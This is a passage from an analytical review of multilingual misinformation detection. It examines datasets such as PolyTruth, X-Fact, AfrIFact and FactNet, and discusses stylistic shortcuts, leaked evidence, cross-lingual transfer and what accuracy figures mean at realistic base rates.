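Every language in the test set was also in the training set. For Greek, the detector learned from a few hundred labelled Greek statements as well as tens of thousands in other languages. A zero-shot detector would have learned only from the other languages.

Gouliev and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual transfer is effective, and suggest that XLM-R handles Greek well partly because of what it learned from other languages. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they trained every detector on all the languages together. Training a detector on only the Greek statements would show how much the other languages add. Training another on everything except Greek would be a true zero-shot test and show how much the Greek labels add.

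Pooling may also make detection worse in languages that already have many labels. Gouliev and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, in which this sometimes happened, although pooling helped languages with few labels.

### Can a detector recognise the corrections by their phrasing?

Most of the false claims in the dataset came through fact-checkers, while a language model wrote most of the true statements. A detector could therefore score well by recognising how the true statements are phrased, without learning anything about truth. Four of the sample pairs in *PolyTruth*, translated into English, show how this might work.

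| Language | False claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain will ban gas ovens in homes from 2025 | The government is only considering subsidies for efficient appliances; no such ban exists |
| Romanian | The government will tax every online bank transaction at 5% in 2025 | The Finance Ministry denies this: there is no bill for such a tax |
| Latvian | Latvia will drop the euro and bring in a digital currency called LVD in 2025 | The Finance Ministry explains that it has no plans to drop the euro or bring in LVD |
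| Estonian | Tallinn's tap water contains dangerous lead and needs boiling | The water company and the Health Board confirm that lead levels are normal and the water is drinkable |

The false claims make bold assertions, while the corrections deny something or report what an official body has confirmed. In the six sample pairs that Gouliev and colleagues print, five of the corrections contain a negation such as "no" or "never", and none of the false claims does. A detector that relied on denials and mentions of ministries would do well on these pairs without any information about the topics. It would probably flag a true report that Latvia will raise its minimum wage, and accept a false report in which a ministry denies that an epidemic exists.

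The false claims may have a recognisable style too. The Spanish one is in quotation marks, and the German one uses a verb form that German journalists use to report other people's claims. Both look like a fact-checker's summary of a rumour rather than the original post.

Six pairs are too few to show how common these patterns are among all 30,243. If phrasing revealed every correction, accuracy should be close to 100%, as it is on the Chinese and Arabic datasets that Ozcelik and colleagues used, but it is 87.1%. A simple classifier that only counts words would be a useful comparison, but *PolyTruth* doesn't include one. If such a classifier came close to RemBERT's accuracy, differences in wording would explain most of the result.

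### Separating machine style from falsehood

In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested directly for this kind of shortcut. They trained RemBERT and mDeBERTa to tell real Russian and Kazakh news articles from versions that a language model had made false or misleading. In their data, machine-written text was always false, the reverse of *PolyTruth*.

They then asked a language model to rewrite 290 true Russian articles without changing any facts. They also collected 290 false stories from a Kazakh fact-checking organisation, some of them translated into Russian. The table shows how often each detector labelled a text false.

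| Russian texts | RemBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by a language model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, altered by a language model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

RemBERT labelled every rewritten true article false, apparently because it had learned to treat machine-written text as false regardless of content. mDeBERTa had the same weakness to a lesser degree, but it still flagged false machine-written articles more often than true ones. Both models also distinguished true from false human-written texts, though Aristombayeva and colleagues point out that the false stories came from different sources than the true ones, so style may have helped there too.

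RemBERT was also the best model in *PolyTruth*, where the shortcut would work in the other direction. It would accept a false claim once a language model had reworded it, and flag a true statement because a person had written it. A similar control for *PolyTruth* would have three steps:

1. Ask the OpenAI model that wrote the corrections to reword false claims from the test set without correcting them.
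2. Collect true statements that people wrote, in the same languages and on the same subjects. The statements that Gouliev and colleagues took from news articles would be a start.
3. Run the trained detector on both sets and count how often its answer is "false".

If RemBERT makes errors equally often on both classes, it flags about 87% of the original false claims and 13% of the corrections. If it relied on content, it would flag a similar share of the reworded false claims and of the true statements by people, respectively. If it flagged only 20% of the reworded claims, or 60% of the true statements, it would be relying on style.

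Better training data could reduce the problem. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that adding real news paraphrased by a language model made detectors less likely to label machine-written text as fake. For *PolyTruth*, the equivalent would be to add false claims paraphrased by a language model, so that a machine-written style would no longer be associated with true claims.

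Another option is to avoid generated text. *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), a multilingual dataset on pro-Kremlin disinformation, takes its trustworthy articles from credible news outlets. A detector can't use machine style there, but it might learn to recognise the outlets, as a detector could with the Reuters articles in Haroon's English data.

### Training examples from a language model

Language models can also write extra training examples for languages that have few. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual Fake News Detection Through LLM-Based Data Augmentation*, used Llama 3 to write several new versions of each article in two multilingual datasets. They varied how many versions they added and whether they added them to the real news, the fake news or both. Adding only fake articles at a rate of 1, presumably one new article for each original, gave the best results.

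Their follow-up, *Addressing data scarcity in multilingual fake news detection*, reports gains of up to 7.7 points. Adding a small number of fake articles again worked most consistently. Choosing new articles by their similarity to the originals worked slightly better than choosing at random. Showing Llama 3 some examples first made its articles more like the originals but did not reliably improve the detector.

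Other studies found smaller gains, or gains that depended on the amount of data:

- *LLM-Driven Text Augmentation across Media and Languages* (2026) reports increases of up to 1.6% in accuracy and 2.4% in F1 for the rarer class, in languages such as Swahili.
- *Beyond Translation* (2025) tested generated claims for fact-checking. F1 rose more on a dataset with about 1,800 examples per language than on two with at least 144,000 training examples each.

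If researchers add generated articles only to the fake class, machine style is again associated with one label. The test set in *PolyTruth* also contains generated text, so relying on style raises a detector's score. If Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested only on the original articles, recognising Llama 3's style would not have raised the scores, and their gains are more believable. But the detector might still flag a true article that a journalist wrote with the help of a language model.

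The risk is greatest when all the fake news is generated. *AzFakeNews*, a dataset in Azerbaijani, combines 3,000 real articles with fake ones produced by a language model. A detector could score highly on it by learning only to recognise machine-written text.

### What 87.1% accuracy means in use

Half of the statements in *PolyTruth* are false, but false posts are usually much rarer on a social network. Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 posts, of which 100 are false. The detector correctly classifies 87.1% of both the false posts and the true ones, matching RemBERT's overall accuracy in *PolyTruth*.

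| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| True posts | 1,277 | 8,623 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,364 | 8,636 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 87 of the 100 false posts but also flags 1,277 true ones, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. As with silver labels, the proportion of correct flags depends on the share s of false posts. For a detector with accuracy a on both classes, it is

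a × s / (a × s + (1 − a)(1 − s))

This rises to 26% if 5% of the posts are false and to 69% if 25% are. A 25% share is plausible for some kinds of content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports about 25% for TikTok in October 2025. That measurement gives more weight to posts that more people see, and Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes its sample as posts on public-interest topics. The share among all posts is probably much lower.

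The detector is too inaccurate to remove posts automatically. Only about 6% of its flags are correct, so it would delete about 15 true posts for every false one. It could still help fact-checkers decide what to read, because the 1,364 flagged posts contain 87 false ones, whereas the same number of randomly chosen posts would contain about 14. To catch the same 87 false posts with half of its flags correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of true posts, down from 12.9%.

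The detector may be right about fewer true posts than the assumed 87.1%. Most of the true statements in *PolyTruth* are generated corrections, while most true posts are written by people, in quite a different style. In the experiment by Aristombayeva and colleagues, mDeBERTa wrongly flagged 22.1% of the true Russian articles written by people. At that rate, a detector would flag nearly 2,200 of the 9,900 true posts. Even if it caught 96 of the 100 false ones, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

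## X-Fact: fact-checkers' verdicts in languages unseen in training

In *X-FACT*, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) collected 31,189 real claims in 25 languages, with verdicts from fact-checking sites for both true and false claims. In *PolyTruth*, by contrast, a language model wrote most of the true statements. Gupta and Srikumar also kept 12 of the languages out of the training data to measure how well a detector works in a language for which it has seen no labels, whereas every test language in *PolyTruth* also appeared in the training data.

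### Seven labels from about 30 sites

Gupta and Srikumar started with 85 non-English fact-checking sites. They dropped 54 because a single verdict made up more than 80% of the claims on each, and they also dropped any site with fewer than 60 claims. Verdicts in X-Fact are therefore more balanced than they usually are on fact-checking sites.

Each site has its own rating scale. Gupta and Srikumar translated the ratings into English and mapped them by hand to seven labels, using a scale developed with the fact-checking organisation Factly. For example, a Brazilian site rated a claim by the politician Henrique Meirelles "exaggerated", which they mapped to "partly true". In *SEEK*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted the training claims with each label.

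| Label | Training claims |
|---|---|
| True | 4,080 |
| Mostly true | 1,380 |
| Partly true or misleading | 4,359 |
| Mostly false | 848 |
| False | 7,515 |
| Unverifiable or hard to categorise | 540 |
| Other | 357 |

Predicting a rating on this scale is harder than choosing between true and false. The line between "false" and "mostly false" depends partly on each site's habits, so two sites might rate the same claim differently. The score, macro F1, counts a near miss as fully wrong and gives "other", with 357 training claims, the same weight as "false", with 7,515.

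X-Fact has three test sets:

| Test | Claims | Languages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sites | 3,826 | 13, all in the training data | In the training data |
| New sites | 2,368 | 5, all in the training data | Not in the training data |
| New languages | 3,381 | 12, none in the training data | Not in the training data |

The language counts come from Kumar and colleagues' breakdown. Gupta and Srikumar count one fewer language in the same-sites and new-sites tests. The unseen languages range from 666 claims (Albanian) to 80 (Sinhala). They include French and Russian, so "unseen" means absent from the labelled training data, not from the pretraining text.

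### The original scores

Gupta and Srikumar fine-tuned mBERT on all the training languages together. Their simplest detector received only the claim. Others also received metadata (the language, the site's name, who made the claim, and the dates of the claim and the review) or evidence from the web. For the evidence, they searched Google for each claim and took the short text snippets that Google shows under the top five results. mBERT turned the claim into a vector c and the snippets into vectors e₁ to e₅, and the detector combined the snippets into one vector:

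e = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α₅e₅

A snippet's weight α was larger when its vector was more similar to c. A final layer then predicted the label from c and e. The table shows macro F1, averaged over four training runs.

| Input | Same sites | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "false") | 0.069 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| Claim | 0.382 | 0.162 | 0.147 |
| Claim and metadata | 0.394 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
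| Claim and random snippets | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Claim and search snippets | 0.389 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Claim, search snippets and metadata | 0.419 | 0.154 | 0.160 |

The best score, about 0.42, comes from the same-sites test. On new sites and in new languages, no detector scored above 0.17, and scores differ between inputs about as much as they vary between training runs.

Search snippets helped little even on familiar sites. When Gupta and Srikumar checked 100 Hindi claims by hand, the snippets held enough information to judge only 45% of them, while the full web pages were enough for 83%. But the full text of five web pages would not fit in mBERT, which accepts only 512 tokens.

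The scoring program probably counted eight labels instead of seven, perhaps because one had a variant spelling. "False" makes up 38.3% of the same-sites test, so always answering "false" gives that label an F1 of 2 × 0.383 / 1.383 = 0.553. Averaged over seven labels, this is 0.079, but the reported score is 0.069, which is 0.553 divided by eight. The new-languages baseline also fits eight labels. If an eighth label was counted, the original scores could be up to an eighth lower than they would be with seven, which makes small differences between them and later studies' scores hard to interpret.

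### New site or new language?

In X-Fact, claims in new languages also come from new sites, so the new-languages score alone cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of site. The new-sites test changes only the site. For the detector that received only the claim, F1 fell by 22 points on new sites and by another 1.5 points in new languages. On these figures, the change of site accounts for about 94% of the loss in new languages.

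That share is probably too high. The new-sites test contains no claims labelled "mostly true" or "mostly false", so a detector that wrongly used either label got an F1 of zero on that label, which lowered its average. If the program averaged over eight labels and two were always zero, leaving those two out would raise the new-sites score from 0.162 to 0.216. The change of site would then account for about 70% of the loss. Both figures are rough because the tests also cover different languages and claims, but the site seems to matter more than the language.

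A detector can easily learn a site's habits from the training data, because in 12 of the 13 training languages all the claims come from a single site. A detector that recognises Georgian, for instance, can learn how often the Georgian site rates claims "false", but that is useless for a new site. The difficulty also arises within one language. The Turkish training claims come from the site Doğruluk Payı and the new-sites claims from Teyit, which may select and rate claims differently. Haroon's detectors failed in a similar way between two Urdu datasets and between two English ones.

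More labels from a different source did not help either. When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English claims from the American site PolitiFact to the training data, average scores fell on all three tests. In new languages, the score of the detector that used claims and metadata fell from 0.167 to 0.144. They suggest scores fell because the English claims were mostly political, while X-Fact covers more general subjects.

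### What wording cannot settle

Meirelles had claimed that social security accounted for 57% of Brazil's budget. The wording would be the same with 37% or 77%, so a detector needs the budget figures to tell that the claim was exaggerated.

On X-Fact's familiar sites, a detector given only the claim nevertheless did almost as well as one also given evidence, presumably because the claim's wording and subject revealed the site's habits. Evidence helps much more when claims lack such clues. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated claims from templates, with about a third each supported, refuted and undecidable from the evidence. A detector given only the claim was right 38.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. With evidence, accuracy rose to 70.1%.

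A large language model may have learned some of the relevant facts in pretraining. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested this on X-Fact claims that made sense without further context. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best method for each language scored between 0.59 in Portuguese and 0.71 in Romanian. These scores are somewhat inflated because the best method differed by language and they used the test results to identify it. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Across nine datasets, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best small model that worked without a search. However, many rumours concern events that happened after a model was trained, so its training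 data cannot cover them.

Searching for evidence also has limits. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before anyone had checked the claim, no page would have said that making the vaccines does not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the mistaken assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from sharks.

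Such cases are common. Glockner and colleagues studied how American fact-checkers had refuted 75 misleading claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to know where the claim came from, for example a satirical article or a misread law. A detector that searches only for the text of a claim cannot reliably trace it to its source.

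### CONCRETE: evidence in other languages

The best evidence for a claim may be in another language. Huang, Zhai and Ji (2022), in *CONCRETE*, built a search program that compares claims and news passages as vectors, whatever their language. They had no examples of claims paired with suitable evidence, so they trained the program on 49,000 BBC articles in seven languages. They machine-translated each headline into a randomly chosen language and trained the program to match it to its passage. For each X-Fact claim, the program passed the five closest passages to an mBERT detector.

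| Source of evidence | Same sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.369 | 0.173 |
| Google snippets | 0.426 | 0.160 |
| BBC, claims and passages translated into English | 0.353 | 0.150 |
| BBC, search program trained on questions | 0.368 | 0.176 |
| BBC, CONCRETE | 0.405 | 0.198 |

CONCRETE's lead of about two points in new languages is statistically significant but small. Google snippets gave the best score on familiar sites but made the detector worse in new languages. Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in the Indonesian data, where snippets containing the word "SALAH" ("wrong") almost always accompanied claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true. The detector could learn to rely on that word, which would not help it in Norwegian. Google also returns unreliable pages, and its snippets for false claims often contradicted each other.

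A detector may find a passage in another language but fail to use it. When Huang and colleagues removed the Indonesian passages, scores fell most in languages with word order similar to Indonesian and even rose in some distant languages, such as Dutch and Marathi. They then translated all the retrieved passages into Indonesian, Portuguese or Arabic, keeping the content the same. Scores again tended to be lower when the passages were in a language further from the claim's.

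### Encoders and large language models

*When Scale Meets Diversity* compares fine-tuned encoders with three large language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. All the models in this table received each claim with search snippets.

| Model | Same sites | New sites | New languages |
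|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.432 |
| XLM-R, only the final layer trained | 0.514 | 0.408 | 0.413 |
| mT5 | 0.476 | 0.222 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 2.5 with LoRA | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 with LoRA | 0.143 | 0.112 | 0.096 |

The team concludes that a small, specialised encoder can be the better choice for this task. But the language models probably scored low because of how the team trained them. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with LoRA on X-Fact claims and search snippets, and it scored 0.40, 0.26 and 0.22 on the same three tests. In the earlier experiment, Qwen had learned almost nothing useful, as it labelled 35.8% of the claims in new languages correctly, while always answering "false" would have been right for 43.5%.

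XLM-R's score of 0.432 in new languages, by contrast, is puzzlingly high, at more than twice what mBERT and mT5 achieved. XLM-R scored 0.413 even when only its final layer was trained, which left its summary vector untuned. One possible explanation is that the XLM-R figures are accuracies rather than macro F1. Always answering "false" would give an accuracy of 46.8% on new sites and 43.5% in new languages, close to XLM-R's 0.476 and 0.432. This is only a guess, and mT5's much lower scores don't fit it. A breakdown by label would settle the question, but the team leaves that to future work.

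### SEEK: whole pages

Kumar and colleagues followed up the finding that full web pages contain more of the necessary evidence than snippets do. They downloaded the pages behind X-Fact's search results and cut them into passages where the topic changed. To find these places, their method, SEEK, compares the average vector of the three sentences before each possible cut with that of the three sentences after it:

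shift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

The program smooths these values and cuts the page where they are in the top 5%. It then selects the five passages closest to the claim and gives them to a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows the range of F1 scores for three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

| Evidence | Same sites | New sites | New languages |
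|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | 0.40–0.46 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.20–0.22 |
| SEEK | 0.64–0.67 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.24–0.30 |
| SEEK, everything translated into English | 0.65–0.66 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.36–0.37 |

Translating both the claims and the pages into English hardly changed the scores on new sites but raised them by 6 to 13 points in new languages. Scores in new languages had been 11 to 15 points lower than on new sites, and translation narrowed the gap to between 2 and 5 points. Much of the remaining loss in new languages therefore seems to come from language itself, and translation recovers most of it. The larger loss comes from moving to a new site, and translation hardly reduces it.

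Another, less encouraging explanation for the gains from whole pages is that some pages already state the verdict. Kumar and colleagues illustrate SEEK with a Hindi rumour about a policewoman who works in the district where her father pulls a rickshaw. The evidence is a fact-check of that rumour, with "fact check" in the headline and the conclusion that the story is untrue. A detector given this article only has to recognise the verdict, but no such article exists yet for a new rumour.

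Glockner and colleagues call this "leaked" evidence and list X-Fact among the affected datasets. Removing the claim's own fact-check from the search results is not enough, because other organisations often check the same claim or repeat the verdict (*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, 2024). A fair test would use only pages published before the first fact-check. Recognising an existing verdict is still useful when an old rumour returns in a new language, but it is a different task from judging a new rumour.

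### FactNet: training claims from Wikipedia

Shen and colleagues built their training data from FactNet rather than from fact-checking sites. FactNet links 1.7 billion statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. They used these to generate claims in ten languages, including English, German and Chinese, and trained a large XLM-R to compare each claim with evidence. They tested it on X-Fact claims in other languages, without training on any X-Fact labels. For comparison, they translated the same training claims into each target language and trained an identical detector on the translations.

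| Language | Trained on translated claims | Trained on FactNet claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.351 | 0.437 |
| Turkish | 0.372 | 0.448 |
| Indonesian | 0.401 | 0.472 |
| Hindi | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Dutch | 0.421 | 0.483 |
| Polish | 0.398 | 0.461 |
| Vietnamese | 0.374 | 0.451 |

In every language, the detector trained on FactNet's original claims scored 6 to 9 points higher in macro F1 than the one trained on the translations. Chang and colleagues, and Ebing and Glavaš, had found that translated training data usually helped, but they combined it with the originals, whereas Shen and colleagues seem to have used the translations alone. A detector trained on both might do better than either of theirs.

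These scores can't be compared with those for CONCRETE or SEEK. Of the seven languages, only Dutch belongs to X-Fact's new-languages test. FactNet's detector assigns one of three labels (supported, refuted or not enough information), and Shen and colleagues don't explain how they matched these to X-Fact's seven. Vietnamese is not in X-Fact, so at least one row must come from other data or be misnamed. The comparison within each row is more useful because both detectors were given the same test.

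### When few reliable pages exist

Evidence can help only if someone has published it. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of their detector's errors, and the most common cause was that the BBC collection contained nothing relevant to the claim. Most of these claims concerned a single country, such as a Norwegian claim that a man with three wives had received three flats in Sweden. A local newspaper or the housing authority might settle it, but an international broadcaster is unlikely to mention it. Huang and colleagues recommend adding reliable news from more countries, but that may be impossible for a language with few trustworthy outlets.

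Wikipedia is no substitute in small languages. The 200 editions with the least evidence in FactNet supply only 2.7% of its passages. Even when a subject had its own page, FactNet's program found a passage supporting a given statement 79% of the time in languages with plenty of text, but only 36% in languages with little. Some of the facts it missed were on the page, but in wording it could not match.

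The search program also has to handle the language. On *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for ten African languages, even the best encoders were poor at finding evidence across languages. The detector then has to interpret the evidence. *ORBIT* (2026) tests small models that check claims against text and images. With English claims, one model's accuracy fell from 48.1% with English evidence to 35.3% with evidence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

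In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave language models the text of fact-checks after another model had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Llama 3.1 correctly answered "refuted" for 80.0% of the English claims, 24.7% of the Greek ones and 17.9% of the Romanian ones. Translation into English raised the Greek figure to 64.2% and the Romanian figure to 50.5%. Nearly all the claims were false, so these figures mostly show how often the model answered "refuted", and a model that always gave that answer would have scored very highly.

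Shah also altered details in the sentences most relevant to each claim. In English, the model's score fell from 80.0% to as little as 16.8%. In a language with many independent news sites, a search can find other pages that contradict a misleading one, but when only a few pages discuss a rumour, the misleading page may be most of the evidence the detector gets.

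## African languages and Bangla: large language models and small fine-tuned ones

Most of the detectors tested on X-Fact were trained on thousands of labelled claims. A large language model can judge a claim without such training, using a prompt that describes the task and includes the claim. This could help in languages such as Hausa and Bangla (also called Bengali) that have few labelled examples of misinformation.

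### How a prompt replaces labels

When a model is prompted, other sources of information take the place of training labels. The instructions list the possible answers and define them, for example by explaining that "refutes" means a document contradicts the claim. A few worked examples can show what a correct answer looks like. The model has already learned the language's vocabulary and grammar, and many facts about the world, from pretraining.

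The model's parameters don't change. It calculates how probable each label is as a continuation of the prompt, and the most probable one is its answer:

answer = the label y with the highest P(y | instructions, examples, document, claim)

Researchers call a prompt without examples "zero-shot" too. Unlike zero-shot transfer, it needs no labelled training texts in any language.

### Claims written by native speakers

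The main test in African languages is *AfrIFact*, released in April 2026. It has 18,256 claims in English and ten African languages. For each African language, three native speakers, working under a coordinator who was also a native speaker, labelled whether a given document supports each claim, refutes it or contains too little information to do either.

The team built the health part by translation because it found few suitable health documents in these languages. It chose 93 English articles from the World Health Organization and had translators put them into all ten languages. Annotators wrote 848 claims about the articles in English, guided by questions from GPT-4.1, and native speakers translated the claims. A program scored the translations, and coordinators and translators revised or flagged the low-scoring ones.

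For the part on culture and news, the team collected Wikipedia articles in each language on local subjects such as food, sport and political leaders, and added news articles where Wikipedia had too little. Annotators then wrote roughly 810 claims in each language.

The health claims are the same in every language, so they allow a fairer comparison between languages. The culture and news claims have more natural wording and local content, but may be harder in one language than in another.

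Annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 to 0.82 for health and about 0.83 for culture and news, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for most of the subjective questions about COVID-19 tweets. Comparing a claim with a document is easier than guessing whether a tweet seems false. But annotators invented the false claims, so AfrIFact can't measure how well a model recognises rumours that people actually spread.

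### Finding the right article

A fact-checking system must find a relevant document before it can judge a claim. The table shows how well the encoder multilingual-e5-large-instruct found the article written in the claim's language, searching a collection that covers all 11 languages. The measure, nDCG@10, is 1 if the right article comes first, falls as the article ranks lower, and is 0 if the article is missing from the top ten. The second column shows how much text each African language has in MADLAD, a large collection of web pages.

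| Language | Web text (MB) | Health | Culture and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Swahili | 2,400 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Hausa | 630 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Amharic | 509 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Shona | 266 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| isiZulu | 257 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Igbo | 251 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Yorùbá | 239 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Oromo | 88 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Twi | 25 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Wolof | 5 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

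All the African languages score below English, but the amount of web text explains little of the difference between them. Wolof, which has the least text, does better than Hausa on health.

AfrIFact's only test across languages asks the encoder to find all 11 versions of a health article. The average score for African-language claims then fell from 0.42 to 0.11. Part of this drop comes from the scoring. An encoder that ranked the version in the claim's language first but found no others would score only

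1 / (1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂11) = 1 / 4.54 = 0.22

On this basis, versions in the claim's own language account for up to 0.09 of the 0.11, so the encoder found few versions in other languages. AfriE5, an encoder adapted to African languages, scored 0.22, of which at most 0.08 came from the claim's own language. It was therefore much better at finding versions in other languages, although it was worse at finding the version in the claim's own language (0.36 against 0.42).

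The system also has to find the relevant sentences within an article. For culture and news in the African languages, BM25, a method that only matches words, averaged 0.54 and beat every encoder, possibly because annotators reused words from the article when they wrote a claim. For health, BM25 scored 0.78 in English but only 0.38 in the African languages. Some of this gap may come from how the data were made, since claims and articles were translated separately and the translators may have chosen different words for the same thing.

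### Judging the claim

In the next test, the model receives the right document with the relevant sentences marked. The table shows accuracy in per cent for GPT-5.2 and AfriqueQwen, a 14-billion-parameter open model further pretrained on African languages. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Language | Health: GPT-5.2, no examples | Health: AfriqueQwen, three examples | Health: AfriqueQwen, fine-tuned | Culture and news: GPT-5.2, no examples | Culture and news: AfriqueQwen, three examples | Culture and news: AfriqueQwen, fine-tuned |
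|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 92.3 | 65.2 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 54.0 |
| Swahili | 82.5 | 86.3 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| Hausa | 78.2 | 84.2 | 64.2 | 86.5 | 77.1 | 57.9 |
| Amharic | 80.9 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 89.7 | 77.0 | 57.1 |
| Shona | 80.8 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| isiZulu | 77.4 | 81.8 | 63.8 | 82.0 | 70.1 | 47.0 |
| Igbo | 79.5 | 83.4 | 61.5 | 84.2 | 78.4 | 50.0 |
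| Yorùbá | 78.5 | 79.3 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 74.6 | 54.0 |
| Oromo | 78.7 | 86.4 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 48.1 |
| Twi | 75.6 | 58.2 | 45.2 | 78.0 | 61.1 | 38.7 |
| Wolof | 73.9 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 79.2 | 44.7 | 42.1 |

GPT-5.2 scored well in every language without labelled examples. On health, its average for the African languages was less than five points below its English score. Its lowest score for culture and news was in Swahili, the African language with the most web text. It did almost as well in Swahili as in English on the same health claims, so the Swahili culture claims are probably harder or less consistently labelled.

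With three examples, AfriqueQwen beat GPT-5.2 on health in seven of the ten African languages, but it did poorly in Twi and Wolof, which have the least web text. It also depended more on the marked sentences. Without them, its average on health fell to 68.5%, while GPT-5.2's rose to 82.5%.

Marking the relevant sentences didn't consistently help the other models either. AfrIFact takes this as a sign that models often rely on what they learned in training instead of the evidence. But the models had the whole document in both tests, so the evidence was available to them even when it wasn't marked. Testing them without the document would show how well they do from training alone.

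### Three examples or 2,328

Without examples, AfriqueQwen scored 33.24% on health claims in English and five other languages. It got 232 of the 698 test claims right each time, so it almost certainly gave every claim the same label. Adding three examples, one per label, raised its English score by 59 points. It can't have learned English from three examples, so it probably learned how to answer. Much of its 43-point average gain in the African languages may have the same cause.

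Fine-tuning on 2,328 labelled claims also gave better results than prompting without examples, but putting three examples in the prompt helped much more. This is surprising, since fine-tuning generally beat prompting for lies written on request. The best fine-tuned version, shown in the table above, was made by training only a small set of added parameters. When the team trained all the parameters, accuracy on health stayed at about 33%. The team did not search for better settings, and the conflicting scores for fine-tuned Llama models on X-Fact suggest that settings can matter a great deal.

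The training data were also less varied than the total suggests. They contain 100 health claims per language, probably the same 100 in all 11 languages. A larger and more varied set might change the result, and so might a fine-tuned encoder such as AfroXLMR, which the team did not test on this task.

As in *PolyTruth*, the training data included every test language, so the experiment doesn't measure how well fact-checking transfers from one language to another.

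### Health videos in Bangla

In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) prompted small language models to find false health claims in Bangla. They used Microsoft's translation service to translate transcripts of 286 English-language videos, mostly on mental health, into Bangla, and two native speakers checked the result. A health expert then identified the claims and judged whether they were true.

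The models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, had to extract the health claims from each transcript and identify which were false. The F1 scores here are computed over the pooled claims from all the videos.

| Model | English F1 | Bangla F1 | Bangla precision | Bangla recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
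| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

What Phi-4 and Qwen3 flagged was usually correct, but they missed about half of what the expert had found. Farid and colleagues sometimes describe these scores as measuring claim extraction and sometimes as measuring misinformation detection, so it is unclear whether the models missed false claims in particular or health claims in general.

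Phi-4 scored 21 points higher in Bangla than in English, while the other models did no better in Bangla. Translation is unlikely to make the task that much easier, so something else probably differed between Phi-4's two runs.

When Farid and colleagues calculated F1 for each video and averaged the results, Phi-4 scored only 0.15 in Bangla. They conclude that the models work well on some videos and fail on others. The calculation may also lower the average, because a program may record F1 as zero for a video with no false claims to detect. If only a quarter of the videos contained false claims, even a perfect detector would then average 0.25.

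Like the translated news datasets, this one contains no rumours that began in the target language. Farid and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so their results don't show how much Bangla labels would help.

### Financial claims in Greek and Bengali

*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 144 financial claims from the American fact-checking site Snopes, 121 of them false. GPT-4.1 translated the claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, native speakers checked the translations, and people rewrote 31 of the Bengali ones. The models received only the claim, so they had to rely on its wording and on what they had learned in training.

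| Model | English: accuracy / macro F1 | Greek: accuracy / macro F1 | Bengali: accuracy / macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% / 0.81 | 89.0% / 0.81 | 88.2% / 0.79 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.8% / 0.76 | 89.6% / 0.80 | 88.9% / 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.9% / 0.68 | 84.7% / 0.69 | 84.7% / 0.71 |
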